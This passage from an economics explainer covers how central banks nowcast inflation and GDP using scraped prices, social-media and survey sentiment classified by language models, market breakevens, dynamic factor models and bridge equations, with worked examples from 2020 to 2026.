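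These weights raised the index, as in the United States, but online prices fell somewhat more than official ones and pulled it down. The Fisher index dropped by about 0.4% straight after the lockdown, while the Paasche index hardly moved. The gap between the Laspeyres and Fisher indices reached 0.3 percentage points, about three times its normal size and in the opposite direction from usual. Customers had moved away from categories with falling prices because the shops were shut. Alvarez and Lein warn that debit card data miss most online shopping, which people tend to pay for by credit card, so their weights probably exaggerate the fall in spending on goods that were still on sale online.

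By 2024, better spending figures were available, and *Measuring Inflation During the Pandemic with the Benefit of Hindsight* (Chowdhury and Dixon, 2024) used them to recalculate inflation in 33 mostly rich countries. It used a Fisher index with spending shares from the national accounts, which cover all household spending. By this measure, official inflation in the second quarter of 2020 was too high in 23 countries and too low in 10. The gap was under 0.1 percentage points in 12 of the 33.

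| Country | Official rate minus recalculated rate, second quarter of 2020 | The same, 2020–21 as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.14 points | +0.29 points |
| Germany | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| United Kingdom | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Spain | +0.78 | −0.14 |
| Norway | +1.61 | −0.46 |

This confirms Cavallo's warning for the United States, where the gap in the spring was even larger than he had estimated. It contradicts his estimate that official Spanish inflation was 0.32 points too low in September 2020.

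Chowdhury and Dixon trace the disagreement to the card data, which leave out cash and bank transfers. In the US card figures, the weight of health care fell by 39% and that of recreation by 60% between January and April 2020, compared with falls of 10% and 12% in the national accounts. Applying one country's card data to another made the error larger. Cavallo used Spanish card data for Europe and estimated a British food share of 29.5% in April 2020, when the true share for that quarter was 11.3%.

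Chowdhury and Dixon's reassessment used monthly spending shares for the United States and quarterly ones for the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and South Korea, but only yearly ones for the other 28 countries. A yearly average mixes April, when restaurants were closed, with August, when many were open. The Spanish figure for the second quarter is therefore weak evidence about the lockdown, although they are probably right that the card data overstated the change. The American result is much firmer because it uses monthly data.

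A sharp change in spending may have little effect on measured inflation, as happened in Britain in 2020. Between the first and second quarters, restaurants and hotels fell from 10.4% of spending to 2.8%, and transport fell from 12.9% to 6.7%. Restaurant prices had been rising and transport prices falling, so the out-of-date weights produced two errors that nearly cancelled, though nobody could have counted on that in advance.

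### How often shops change their prices

A scraped index records price changes as they happen, so an analyst can build one without assuming anything about how often shops reprice. The analyst needs such an assumption to fill gaps in the data or to predict how quickly a rise in costs will affect shop prices.

Gautier and Prades compared the year to March 2023, when food prices were rising fast, with the 21 months after it. Excluding promotions, 8.6% of food prices changed each week on average in the first period and 5.5% in the second. Price increases were about the same size in both periods, at 12.4% and 12.9%, but they were more common in the first, when they made up two thirds of the changes, compared with about half later. Counting both increases and cuts, the average change was 4.1% in the first period and 0.6% in the second.

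The faster pace matters for prediction. If every product were equally likely to change price, a weekly rate of 5.5% would mean that shops had repriced about 52% of products at least once after 13 weeks. At 8.6%, they would have repriced about 69%. A model fitted to calm years would therefore underestimate how quickly higher costs reach consumers, at a time when the central bank most needs an accurate forecast.

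Filling gaps with the last known price is also riskier when prices are rising quickly. Food prices in the sample rose by about 0.3% a week in late 2022, so filling a two-week gap this way would have missed a rise of about 0.6%. These prices barely rose in 2024, so the same method would have missed almost nothing.

Other prices followed the same pattern. SUERF's *Consumer price stickiness in the euro area during an inflation surge*, a brief from an association of central bankers and academics, reports that firms changed prices more often in 2022 and 2023 for products with a larger share of imported energy in their costs. In 2024, the share of service prices changing was still about two percentage points above its pre-pandemic average. Prices scraped from supermarket websites would not have shown this, because they don't include services such as haircuts and hotel rooms.

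Alvarez and Lein found that the pandemic lockdown had no significant effect on the overall share of Swiss prices that moved each week, though for food the share rose from 3.5% before the lockdown to 5.5% during the reopening. A shock can therefore sharply change what people buy while prices move about as often as before, or make prices move more often while people keep buying much the same things. The ECB is still watching the second possibility, which Wieland discussed in a November 2026 post.

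Averaging over time can hide a sudden repricing. In Forteza and colleagues' daily data, the Spanish supermarket had passed on 87.5% of the tax cut after one week, compared with 62.5% in weekly averages of the same prices. If an official monthly index also averages over time, a nowcaster has to average the daily prices in the same way before comparing the two.

### Which figure the nowcast should match

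Official indices have a fixed basket too, so a nowcaster trying to predict what the statistical office will publish should use the office's weights, however out of date they are. Evidence from Poland supports this. Strasser and colleagues compared three online indices of Polish food prices with official food inflation. The first used the raw data, the second sorted and weighted products by simple dictionary rules, and the third used an exact classification with official weights. Only the third stayed close to the official figure, including during Covid-19 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

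To match the official index, a nowcaster has to copy both the basket and the way statisticians fill in missing prices. In April 2020, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) could not price 90 items, which made up about 20% of the CPI basket. It estimated their prices from the movement of similar items or the wider category, or repeated earlier prices. A nowcaster who used actual web prices for those items might have ended up further from the official figure.

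The weights also change on the statistics office's timetable. For 2021, the ONS switched to weights based on 2020 spending, which cut the weight of restaurants and hotels from 9.6% to 6.9%. By the third quarter of 2021, people had gone back out and the category's actual share of spending was 11.9%, but a nowcaster aiming at the official figure still had to use 6.9%.

Using the official basket protects the nowcast against one kind of error only. Returning to the lockdown example, in which the official index fell by 0.55% and the lockdown basket rose in price by 0.85%, the two errors look like this:

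| How the nowcaster builds the index | Result | Error about the official figure | Error about the lockdown basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official weights, all prices correct | −0.55% | 0.00 points | −1.40 points |
| Lockdown weights, all prices correct | +0.85% | +1.40 | 0.00 |
| Fisher index, all prices correct | +0.10% | +0.65 | −0.75 |
| Official weights, food inflation measured one point too low | −0.70% | −0.15 | −1.55 |

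Better data collection can remove the part of the last row's error that comes from food prices, but not the 1.40 points that come from the basket. Economists who test a nowcast only against the official figure will never find the basket error, because the official figure contains it too.

Economists do not agree on how large it was in 2020. Chowdhury and Dixon recount an argument by Diewert and Fox that when a restaurant closed, the price of its meals in effect rose to whatever level would have put off every customer. On that view, the cost of living rose by more than any of these indices shows, and scraping could not measure the difference because nobody posts such a price.

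A central bank can deal with the two errors by producing a nowcast of the official index with the official weights and a separate estimate with the best current spending data, which card payments alone do not provide. The nowcast is the number to compare with the inflation target. The separate estimate helps a committee judge how strong demand is. Chowdhury and Dixon conclude that official inflation was less informative than usual about demand in the first wave of the pandemic. A committee that saw only the official inflation figure of 0.35% for the United States in April 2020 would have thought price pressure was weaker than one that also saw Cavallo's estimate of 1.06%.

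## Turning sentiment into an indicator

A price index records what shops charge. It doesn't show whether households are about to cut back or firms plan to raise prices next quarter, so central-bank economists also use sentiment indicators, which are numbers that represent how people see the economy. They build these indicators from household surveys, news and social media, conversations with firms, and financial markets.

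### Whose view each source captures

Survey organisations ask a sample of households about their finances, the wider economy and the inflation they expect. The two best-known American surveys come from the University of Michigan and the Conference Board, a business research group. These organisations choose whom to ask, so they can aim for a cross-section of the country.

A newspaper index reflects what editors decide to print, whereas on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums, users pick the stories, vote on them and argue about them. Boss, Longo and Onorante (2025), in *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, treat the users' choice of stories as a useful filter on the news. But people who post online are self-selected, and Saito and Tsugawa (2026), in *Learning Inflation Narratives from Reddit*, warn that Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more comfortable with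 technology than the general population.

Firms set prices and wages, so their plans directly affect inflation. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) has interviewed firms since 2001 and now speaks to about 75 a month. Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, explain that most of these contacts are executives of medium-sized and large organisations. Small firms are represented mainly by industry associations.

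Market prices reflect investors' views. In an inflation swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be, so the fixed rate is a rough guide to the inflation traders expect. Fixings are swaps on a single month's published figure. Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money when they are wrong, but many trade to insure themselves rather than to express a view.

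### From posts to a daily index

To build an index from text, a researcher starts with a source and a list of keywords. Boss and colleagues at the European Commission used 759,179 submissions and about 25 million comments posted on the forum r/europe from 2012 to 2023. They kept submissions containing "inflation", "deflation", "hyperinflation" or "price", which left 4,825, or about 1.1 a day. A similar list for unemployment left 1,934.

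Fan, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series*, did the same for China with 25 keywords, several of them about housing. They collected 119.8 million posts from 2019 to 2023 on the social network Weibo, many of which were advertisements. To remove these, they had GPT-4 label a sample of 20,000 posts, then used the labels to train smaller language models that sorted the rest. Only 5.79 million posts (4.8%), or about 3,200 a day, were classified as real comments on inflation.

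The filter has to catch nearly all advertisements. Suppose that on one day 50 consumers write about prices, 40 to complain of rises and 10 to report cuts, while 950 advertisements announce discounts. If the filter catches 95% of the advertisements, about 48 get through. The index then counts 40 posts about rising prices and 58 about falling ones, so it shows falling prices even though most consumers reported rises. A shopping festival, when shops advertise more, would push the index down further even if consumers' posts did not change.

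The researcher then scores each item. The older method uses a word list that counts "rise" and "jump" as signs of higher inflation, and "fall", "drop" and "down" as signs of lower inflation. It would count the post "They say inflation is down, but my shopping bill isn't" as a sign of falling inflation, although its author meant the opposite.

Boss and colleagues instead used Meta's Llama 3 language model to label each item UP, DOWN or NEUTRAL, depending on where it suggested inflation was heading. They compared its labels with their own hand labels for 483 submissions, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a label is right with the share of true cases it catches. The model scored about 0.71 for inflation and 0.75 for unemployment. Two published word lists scored between 0.29 and 0.34, roughly what random guessing among three labels would achieve.

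Word lists can do much better on tidy prose. When Gray and colleagues searched the RBA's interview notes for paragraphs about wages or labour, their word list scored 0.93 and their language model 0.83. This task was easier because the software had to identify only the topic, not the direction, and RBA staff write their notes to a template. The language model that rated the notes' tone treated "Wages rose by 4 per cent" as strongly positive, because its training data came from people judging what news would do to a company's share price.

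Next come the daily or monthly totals. The usual formula is the net balance:

Net balance = 100 × (U − D) ÷ N

Here U is the number of items that point to higher inflation, D the number that point to lower inflation, and N the total, including neutral items. If six of ten posts point up, two point down and two are neutral, the result is +40. Michigan's researchers build their sentiment index from the same kind of balance between favourable and unfavourable answers, and Saito and Tsugawa use the formula without the 100. Fan and colleagues give each post a score between 0 and 1 and average the scores for each day.

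Boss and colleagues use U − D without dividing by N. Ten posts with the mix above give 4, and twenty with the same mix give 8, so their index rises when people talk more about inflation as well as when they become more worried. They also average each post's label with those of its comments and relabel the post if the average crosses a threshold. This changed 11% of the inflation labels.

With about one post a day, the raw index is mostly noise. The version that did best for overall euro area inflation averages the previous 60 days. Because a typical post in that average is a month old, the index can be slow to reflect a change even though it updates every day.

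Last, the researcher converts the index into points of inflation. The usual way is to measure how many standard deviations (typical distances from the average) the index is from its average, and to estimate from past data how much inflation goes with each one. This again assumes stability, this time in how people's talk about prices relates to inflation. Suppose that in calm years each standard deviation went with 0.5 points of inflation. A reading three standard deviations above average then gives a nowcast 1.5 points above normal. If each standard deviation now goes with 2 points, inflation is really 6 points above normal and the nowcast is 4.5 points too low.

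### How well text indices track inflation

Boss and colleagues tested their Reddit index on data from 2018 to 2023 against a simple model that predicts inflation from the previous month's figure, comparing root mean squared errors (RMSE), the usual measure of typical error. For overall inflation, the model with the Reddit index had 72% of the simple model's error, compared with 85% with the best inflation swap, 93% with the best newspaper index and almost 100% with the oil price. For food inflation, the Reddit figure was 68%. The gains for unemployment were smaller, at 83% of the simple model's error, and mostly not statistically significant.

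The Reddit indices probably perform worse than the reported figures suggest. The researchers built 120 versions of each index and reported the one that did best on the test data, whereas they had only five swaps to choose from. The best version averaged 60 days of posts for overall inflation and 365 days for core inflation, and nobody in 2018 could have known to choose those periods. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, so its training data may also have included how the inflation surge ended, which could have influenced how it labelled posts from 2021. This problem is worse when researchers ask a language model for the nowcast itself.

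The timing of the gains is more informative than their size. Swaps did better than Reddit after the Covid-19 recession and through the first part of the inflation surge, and Reddit did better once inflation began to fall. Boss and colleagues infer that opinion on social media turned faster than financial markets did. This is plausible, but the evidence covers only one rise and one fall in inflation.

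The Chinese evidence is thinner still, because Fan and colleagues had only 60 monthly inflation figures. They held back the last 8 to 15 months of figures and predicted them using Weibo posts from the same months. On average, their best model's error was 85% of that of a model that used only past inflation, and it made 71% fewer mistakes about whether prices had risen or fallen in a month. A simpler model that used the posts' topics but not the scored index reduced the error to 87%, so the scoring helped mainly with direction. The test periods all end in December 2023 and overlap heavily, which makes them close to a single test. Fan and colleagues say the index can't replace the CPI, partly because a language model may give different answers from one run to the next.

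Saito and Tsugawa studied American forums on food, cars, property, travel and frugal living from 2012 to 2022. Three people labelled each of 1,239 training posts, and all agreed on only 67%. The best language model, trained on most of these labels, matched the human label 78% of the time. The monthly index had a correlation of 0.91 with the CPI.

That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because Saito and Tsugawa compared their index with the level of the CPI and not with its rate of change. The level keeps rising when inflation falls from 8% to 3%, and almost anything that drifted upwards over the decade would correlate with it. They also compared the index with the inflation rate that households in the Michigan survey expected, which is a more useful test. The ordinary correlation was 0.75, but the correlation between the rankings of the months was only 0.20. A few months of very high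 readings in 2021 and 2022 probably produced most of the 0.75 correlation. The study is better evidence that people on Reddit noticed the surge in inflation than that their posts can be used to tell 2% inflation from 3%.

### What firms tell the central bank

Gray and colleagues' tool searches the notes of about 22,000 RBA interviews. To collect the price changes that firms report, the software keeps paragraphs that mention prices, a number and "per cent". One language model extracts the figure, another classifies it as a rise or a fall, and the software discards the highest and lowest tenth of the figures for each year. The resulting series had a correlation of 0.77 with CPI inflation when the two were shifted in time to fit best, which leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. The series also mixes past price changes with the ones firms expect, because the team found no reliable way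 to separate them.

The team could check the method on wages because RBA staff had been recording wage figures by hand. For a single interview, the two sets of figures differed by half a percentage point on average, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and over time the two series had a correlation of 0.92.

The team then nowcast quarterly wage growth for 39 quarters, from 2015 to 2024. The RBA's usual model uses unemployment, underemployment, expected inflation and past wage growth. The team added 22 indicators from the interviews and used the lasso, a statistical method that drops unhelpful indicators.

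| Nowcast of quarterly wage growth | Typical error (RMSE) before Covid-19, points | Typical error, whole period, points |
|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 0.089 | 0.192 |
| Usual model with the lasso | 0.061 | 0.182 |
| Interview indicators added, with the lasso | 0.055 | 0.153 |
| RBA staff's published judgement | 0.069 | 0.133 |

Before the pandemic, most of the improvement came from the lasso and little from the interviews. The interviews mattered when the economy changed. In the year to September 2022, the usual model put wage growth at 2.7% when it was 3.4%, largely because the model did not capture a shortage of skilled workers that firms were describing to the RBA. Including the interviews would have cut the error from 0.7 percentage points to about 0.2.

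Staff judgement still did best over the whole period, but staff finalise it about a month after the model runs, and its lead came almost entirely from the first half of 2020. One indicator that the lasso kept in every quarter was also a human judgement, the score that staff give each firm for the wage growth it expects.

### Does a gloomy consumer spend less?

For decades, consumer sentiment seemed to track spending. According to the Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026), the correlation between Michigan's sentiment index and yearly growth in consumer spending, measured over ten-year windows, averaged 0.69 before 2020 and is now close to zero. For the Conference Board's index, it has fallen from 0.60 to about 0.35.

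A high correlation does not guarantee that sentiment is useful to forecasters, because people feel better when jobs are plentiful and pay is rising, and forecasters already have figures on both. The Kansas City Fed's *Forecasting with Feelings*, published in May 2025, compared two sets of spending forecasts, one based on past spending and income and the other on those plus sentiment. Over 30 years the two sets were nearly the same. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that month that "the link between sentiment data and consumer spending has been weak".

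In 2022 the link between sentiment and spending broke down. Michigan's index hit a record low in early June, while the Conference Board's still looked healthy in May, as the Kenan Institute's *Can the Fed Brake Inflation (Expectations) Without Breaking the Economy?* pointed out at the time. Spending stayed strong anyway. According to the University of Michigan's *Consumer sentiment declines amid concerns about inflation, unemployment* (2025), this was partly because people hated the price rises but were confident about their incomes.

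By September 2025 that confidence had weakened. Nearly 70% of Michigan's respondents expected prices to rise faster than their incomes, up from less than 60% a year earlier, and the index had dropped from 70.3 to 55.1. Spending growth did slow, to about 2% in 2025 and an annual rate of 1.3% over the first five months of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026), part of its July report to Congress. The index correctly signalled a slowdown but greatly overstated its size. In mid-2026 it stood at 48.9. In *US sentiment underlines K-shaped consumer strife*, the Dutch bank ING calculated that in the past such a reading would have gone with spending falling by about 1.5% a year. The Chicago Fed's figure for actual growth in the year to April was 2.1%.

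That is a gap of 3.6 points. Consumer spending makes up roughly two thirds of American GDP, so an economist who had trusted the old relationship would have underestimated GDP growth by about 2.4 points.

ING's explanation is that richer households, whose homes and shares have gained value, now drive spending. A survey that counts every respondent equally would miss this. If the richest fifth of households do 40% of the spending and raise it by 5% while everyone else's stays the same, total spending grows by 2%, even if the other four-fifths feel no better off.

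### Changes in the survey and in who answers

Some of the gap comes from a change in the survey method. Michigan's researchers interviewed people by telephone until April 2024, when they switched to a web questionnaire, and the average answer became gloomier. Economists at the Chicago Fed compared the index with the Conference Board's and with four daily measures drawn from polls, news and social media. They estimate that the switch lowered Michigan's index by about 10 points at first and that recent readings are 25 to 30 points too low.

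The Chicago Fed's model forecast that spending would grow by 1.3% in the year to October 2026 using Michigan's published index, and by 2.0% using the corrected one. But 93% of the corrected index comes from Morning Consult, a polling firm that asks the same questions as Michigan, so the 25 to 30 points are mostly the difference between two surveys. Morning Consult also collects its answers online, so the Chicago economists doubt that the move to the web is the whole explanation.

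Politics is another possible cause, since Americans tend to rate the economy more highly when their own party holds the presidency. Suppose a third of respondents support the party that wins an election, a third support the party that loses and a third support neither. If the winners' index rises by 20 points, the losers' falls by 40 and the third group's stays the same, the average drops by almost 7 points even if nobody's finances have changed. Changing how respondents are recruited can have a similar effect by altering the mix of parties.

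*Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It*, from the economics newsletter Stay-At-Home Macro, describes a debate over whether surveys like the University of Michigan's still reveal the views people act on. It argues for watching them anyway, because worried households may change their spending or ask for higher pay.

The stronger argument for sentiment is speed. Michigan publishes a first reading within the month, whereas the official spending figures arrive about a month after it ends. But when the Chicago Fed's economists tested their models on the data available at the time, adding either sentiment index mostly made the forecasts worse from 2022 onwards. The corrected index began to help only in late 2025. The evidence is better for text and interviews about prices and wages, particularly in unusual years. One likely reason is that firms reporting their own wage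 rises are describing decisions they have made, whereas households can call the economy terrible without having decided anything.

### Expected inflation and the Fed in 2025

In the spring of 2025, as new tariffs approached, the Fed had to judge Michigan's survey on another question. The survey asks people what inflation they expect over the next year and over the next five to ten years. Central banks watch the long-run answer closely because it may affect wages and prices.

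Michigan's measures of expected inflation rose. On 19 March 2025 the Fed left its interest rate unchanged (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference*, 2025). According to *A good part of higher inflation forecasts is due to tariffs* (2025), from the financial news site investingLive, Powell called the Michigan rise an outlier, though one the Fed took notice of, and said market measures of longer-term expectations were flat or slightly down. The Conference Board's *Fed Keeps Cutting Bias amid “Transitory” Tariff Inflation* concluded that he had discounted the rise. In an April speech quoted by the economics blog Calculated Risk (2025), he said most survey measures of long-run expectations still appeared well anchored.

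There were good reasons for this, since other surveys did not show the same rise and Michigan had changed its method less than a year before. But the Michigan survey, whose jump had influenced the Fed in June 2022, was now an outlier, and economists can't tell in advance whether an outlier is wrong or is showing a real change before other surveys do.

Later figures only partly settle the question. Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure rose from 2.5% in May 2025 to 4.1% in May 2026, so households who feared higher prices in the near term were right, although an unpredictable energy shock caused part of the rise. Powell's reading of the long run has held up so far. In spring 2026, professional forecasters still expected inflation to average 2.1% over the five years beginning in 2031.

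### What market prices contain

The market measure that Powell cited is the breakeven rate, the difference in yield between an ordinary government bond and one whose payments rise with the CPI. The ten-year and five-year breakevens imply an average rate for years six to ten. If the ten-year rate is 2.3% and the five-year rate is 2.5%, the later years average about 2.1%. If the two rates rise to 2.4% and 2.7%, the later years still average about 2.1%. Investors can therefore expect higher inflation soon without expecting it to last.

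The Federal Reserve's July 2026 report calls such measures "inflation compensation", because they include more than expected inflation:

Breakeven = expected inflation + payment for inflation risk − payment for illiquidity

Holders of ordinary bonds want a risk premium, which is extra yield in case inflation turns out higher than they expect. Holders of inflation-linked bonds want an illiquidity premium because their bonds are harder to sell quickly, and this narrows the breakeven, the difference between the two yields. If investors expect 2.0% inflation and the two premiums are 0.5 and 0.2 points, the breakeven is 2.3%. If expected inflation then rises to 2.4% while market stress raises the illiquidity premium to 0.6, the breakeven is still 2.3%. A flat breakeven like the one Powell mentioned is reassuring only if both premiums have stayed about the same, and economists can only estimate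 them. Inflation swaps largely avoid the illiquidity premium but still include a risk premium.

Market prices also react to the central bank. Suppose a bank announces an inflation forecast of 2.0% for next year, while traders would expect 3.0% from their own information. If they give the bank's forecast a weight of 70%, the swap rate settles near 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 3.0, or 2.3%. The bank's economists may take this as outside support for their forecast and average the two, which gives 2.15%. They would think they had given the market half the weight, but their own forecast has 85% of the weight and the traders' information only 15%. They could work back to the traders' 3.0% if they knew the 70% weight, but they don't.

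Markets are most misleading in this way when investors trust the central bank most. If they are sure that it will bring inflation back to 2%, long-run inflation swaps will stay near 2% almost regardless of what happens to prices this year. This is useful evidence of their trust, but weak evidence of whether policy is tight enough to justify it.

Both problems are smaller for fixings. The risk payment on a contract that lasts a few weeks is usually small, and no rate decision can change this month's inflation. But traders read public nowcasts such as the Cleveland Fed's before they agree a price, so an economist who adds fixings to a nowcasting model may count some of the model's inputs twice.

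## Combining the indicators in one model

Halfway through a month, a nowcaster may have a daily food index from shop websites, a sentiment balance, market prices and last month's official figures. These measure different things, cover different dates and often conflict. A nowcasting model combines them into one estimate by giving each a weight, and most of the assumptions about stability are built into those weights.

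### Data that arrive at different times

*Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) lists how quickly American figures came out in January 2011. The Philadelphia Fed published its survey of manufacturers 10 days before the month ended. The purchasing managers' index, another survey of firms, came out 3 days after the month ended, the unemployment rate 7 days after, industrial production and the CPI 14, consumer spending 29, and imports and exports 43.

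With those delays, an economist working on 10 February would have had oil prices up to the day before, the purchasing managers' index and the unemployment rate for January, industrial production and consumer spending for December, and trade figures only up to November. Economists call this uneven end of a dataset the ragged edge. Ending every series in November would make the dataset even but discard the most recent information.

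One solution is to predict the missing months of each series separately and then treat the data as complete. If retail sales have been published for January and February, a small auxiliary model predicts March, and the average of the three months goes into an equation for the quarter. The equation is called a bridge equation because it connects monthly data to a quarterly figure.

Another way to combine series published with different delays is to shift each one forward until its latest value lines up with the others, as mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regressions do. The equation then measures how well, for example, a two-month-old trade figure predicts GDP. Because the pattern of delays changes as new data come out, the economist has to estimate a separate equation for each pattern.

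The most general method puts all the series in one model and treats missing figures as unknowns. An algorithm called the Kalman filter updates the model's estimates with the available figures and predicts the missing ones. It can also combine monthly and quarterly data, since quarterly GDP can be treated as a monthly series with two figures missing in every three months.

Quarterly GDP growth depends unevenly on monthly growth, and the model has to account for this. For the first quarter, monthly growth from November to March counts in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. A lasting 0.9% fall in output lowers first-quarter growth by 0.9 points if it happens in January, but by only 0.3 points if it happens in March. Most of the rest shows up in the second quarter. A nowcast can therefore be right about the quarter's growth and still be a poor guide to the state of the economy at the end of the quarter.

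### The dynamic factor model

When oil prices rise, producer prices, import prices and firms' answers about their costs tend to rise together. A dynamic factor model uses this to explain many indicators by a few unobserved common movements, called factors. In its simplest form it has two equations:

Indicator = its average + loading × factor + error

Factor this month = a × factor last month + shock

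The loading measures how strongly an indicator responds to the factor. Suppose the factor stands for price pressure and is at 2, in units of its usual variation. If producer prices have a loading of 0.9, they should be 1.8 units above their average. If they are actually 2.3 units above it, the remaining 0.5 is the error, which reflects something particular to producer prices that month. The second equation carries the factor forward from one month to the next, so the model can estimate it even in months with little data.

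Economists can't observe the factor, so they have to estimate it and the loadings together. A common procedure starts with a rough guess at the factor, estimates the loadings from it, uses those loadings to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing.

The basic version assumes that each loading stays constant, so that producer prices respond to price pressure in 2026 as they did in 2006. It also assumes that the errors keep the same typical size, follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, in which very large values almost never occur, and are unrelated across indicators. Bańbura and colleagues cite work showing that estimates of the factors remain reliable under some violations of the last two assumptions when the dataset is large enough. That result does not cover loadings that change over time.

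### One update by hand

Suppose the nowcast for inflation is 2.2% with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that it should fall within 0.3 points of the truth about two thirds of the time. A new indicator, perhaps an index of scraped prices, points to 2.8%, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. The Kalman filter combines the two like this:

Weight = 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36

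New nowcast = 2.2 + 0.36 × (2.8 − 2.2) = 2.42

New standard deviation = √(0.09 × (1 − 0.36)) = 0.24

The nowcast moves about a third of the way towards the indicator and becomes more precise. The weight depends on the indicator's past errors. Economists in effect get the 0.4 by comparing what the indicator implied in earlier months with the official figures. If its errors had been twice as large, at 0.8, the weight would be 0.12 and the new nowcast 2.27%.

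The new standard deviation does not depend on what the indicator shows. If the scraped index had shown 6%, the nowcast would have become 3.57%, and its standard deviation would still have been 0.24. The typical gap between the indicator and the old nowcast should be 0.5 points, but in this case the gap would have been 3.8. An economist who saw a gap that large would suspect faulty data or an upheaval in the economy, and would be less certain than before.

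The New York Fed rebuilt its model partly to deal with this. In the version Almuzara and colleagues describe, the typical sizes of errors and shocks can change over time, and an occasional one-off shock can be two to five times the normal size. When one series starts to differ a lot from the model's predictions, the estimation raises that series' error size, which lowers its weight. When related series all do so together, the estimation raises the size of the shocks to the factor, so the nowcast responds more.

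In the example, doubling the size of the indicator's error gives a nowcast of 2.27%. If instead the uncertainty about inflation itself rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the indicator's weight becomes 0.61 and the nowcast 2.57%. The same reading therefore moves the estimate by 0.07 percentage points if the model treats the surprise as a quirk of one series, and by 0.37 if it treats the surprise as a change in the economy.

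Scraped prices can mislead a model that assumes its indicators' errors are unrelated. Suppose a second scraped index, also with an error size of 0.4, points to 2.8% as well. Under that assumption, the filter raises the nowcast again, to 2.52%, and cuts the standard deviation to 0.21. But if both indices come from the same few supermarket websites, they may share most of their errors. In that case the second reading adds little, and the nowcast should stay close to 2.42%, with a standard deviation close to 0.24.

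### Explaining a revision

A factor model also predicts every indicator before it comes out. The gap between the released figure and that prediction is the news, and the change in the nowcast is a weighted sum:

Revision = sum of weight × (released figure − predicted figure)

In the worked example, the news is 0.6, the weight is 0.36 and the revision is about 0.22. A figure that matches the prediction leaves the nowcast unchanged. A strong figure can lower the nowcast if the model predicted a stronger one. For example, if the model predicted a 1.0% rise in retail sales and the official figure is 0.6%, the news is −0.4 and the nowcast falls.

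Staff can add up the contributions by type of data and tell a committee which releases moved the estimate. For example, the New York Fed's nowcast for the first quarter of 2023 fell on 20 January mainly because retail sales and industrial production were lower than the model had predicted. UCL's MacroMonitor publishes the same kind of breakdown for Britain.

A nowcast can change because statisticians revise old figures or staff re-estimate the model, as well as because new data are released. According to Almuzara and colleagues, re-estimated parameters and changes in the treatment of outliers accounted for 6.3% of the movement in the New York Fed's reconstructed nowcasts in 2017–19 and 19.0% in 2021–22. The average quarterly movement also rose between those periods, from 4.8 points to 26.5. Larger movements made it more important to explain why the estimate had changed, and a committee member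 who asked would more often have heard that the model had changed.

### Euro area inflation in March 2026

The Central Bank of Ireland's model, which followed euro area inflation through the first weeks of the Iran conflict, works on these principles. Its 47 series are 21 official price series, 12 surveys, 5 market measures of expected inflation and 9 commodity series, such as Brent crude oil, European gas and wheat. The model has a global factor and separate factors for financial, survey and official data. Commodity and market prices can affect the estimates for surveys and official figures in the same month, but not the other way round, because official figures for a month come out too late to move markets during it.

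At the start of March, the only March data were commodity and market prices. The model uses each price's average for the month so far, so on Friday 6 March the "March" oil price was the average of one week.

| Date | Nowcast of March inflation | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 1.88% | France's February prices had come in higher than the model predicted |
| 6 March | 2.39% | Energy prices had surged after 28 February; the euro area's February inflation (1.9%) was also above the prediction |
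| 19 March | – | The ECB's Governing Council met |
| 27 March | 2.62% | The average now covered almost a whole month of higher energy prices |
| 31 March | – | First official estimate: 2.5% |
| Mid-April | – | Final official figure: 2.60% |

About 70% of the total rise in the nowcast came in the first week. With the weight of 0.36 from the worked example, that week's figures would have to imply about 3.3% to move the estimate from 1.88% to 2.39%. The actual weights are based on how consumer prices followed commodity prices in data going back to 2005.

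The early jump could have proved too large. If oil had spiked for a week and then fallen back, the first week's average would have overstated the month's, and the nowcast would have had to come down again. The model also assumed that higher oil and gas prices would reach households as quickly as in the past. A cap on fuel prices that month would have made that assumption false.

When the Irish economists ran the model without the commodity series, its typical error rose from 0.45 to 0.66 points in 2022, the year of the previous energy shock, and from 0.23 to 0.31 in the first months of 2026. In the much calmer year of 2025 it barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.14. By contrast, Bańbura and colleagues found that daily financial data, including the oil price, did not make nowcasts of US GDP more accurate. To be useful, an early indicator also needs a close link to the figure being nowcast, as fuel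 costs have to consumer prices.

### Bridge models

Other models build GDP from its parts. Higgins (2014) set out the method behind the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow, and the Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025) lists the changes since. The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate a single factor for the whole economy from 126 monthly series.
2. Predict the missing months of each series that feeds into GDP, using its own past and the factor.
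3. Turn the monthly series into growth in a component of GDP with bridge equations. The one for home improvements, for example, uses sales at building-materials and garden shops and the number of people working for remodelling firms.
4. For most components, average that result with a prediction from a separate model that uses only quarterly data.
5. Add up the 13 components in the way the official statisticians do.

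The fourth step also bases its weights on past accuracy. Suppose the bridge equations put growth in equipment investment at 4%, the quarterly model puts it at 1%, and the bridge result has a weight of 0.7. The estimate is then 3.1%, and if equipment makes up 5% of GDP, it adds about 0.16 points to GDP growth. Since January 2023, the Atlanta Fed has given recent quarters more weight in this calculation for components other than consumer spending, mainly to increase the influence of monthly trade data on its goods trade estimates.

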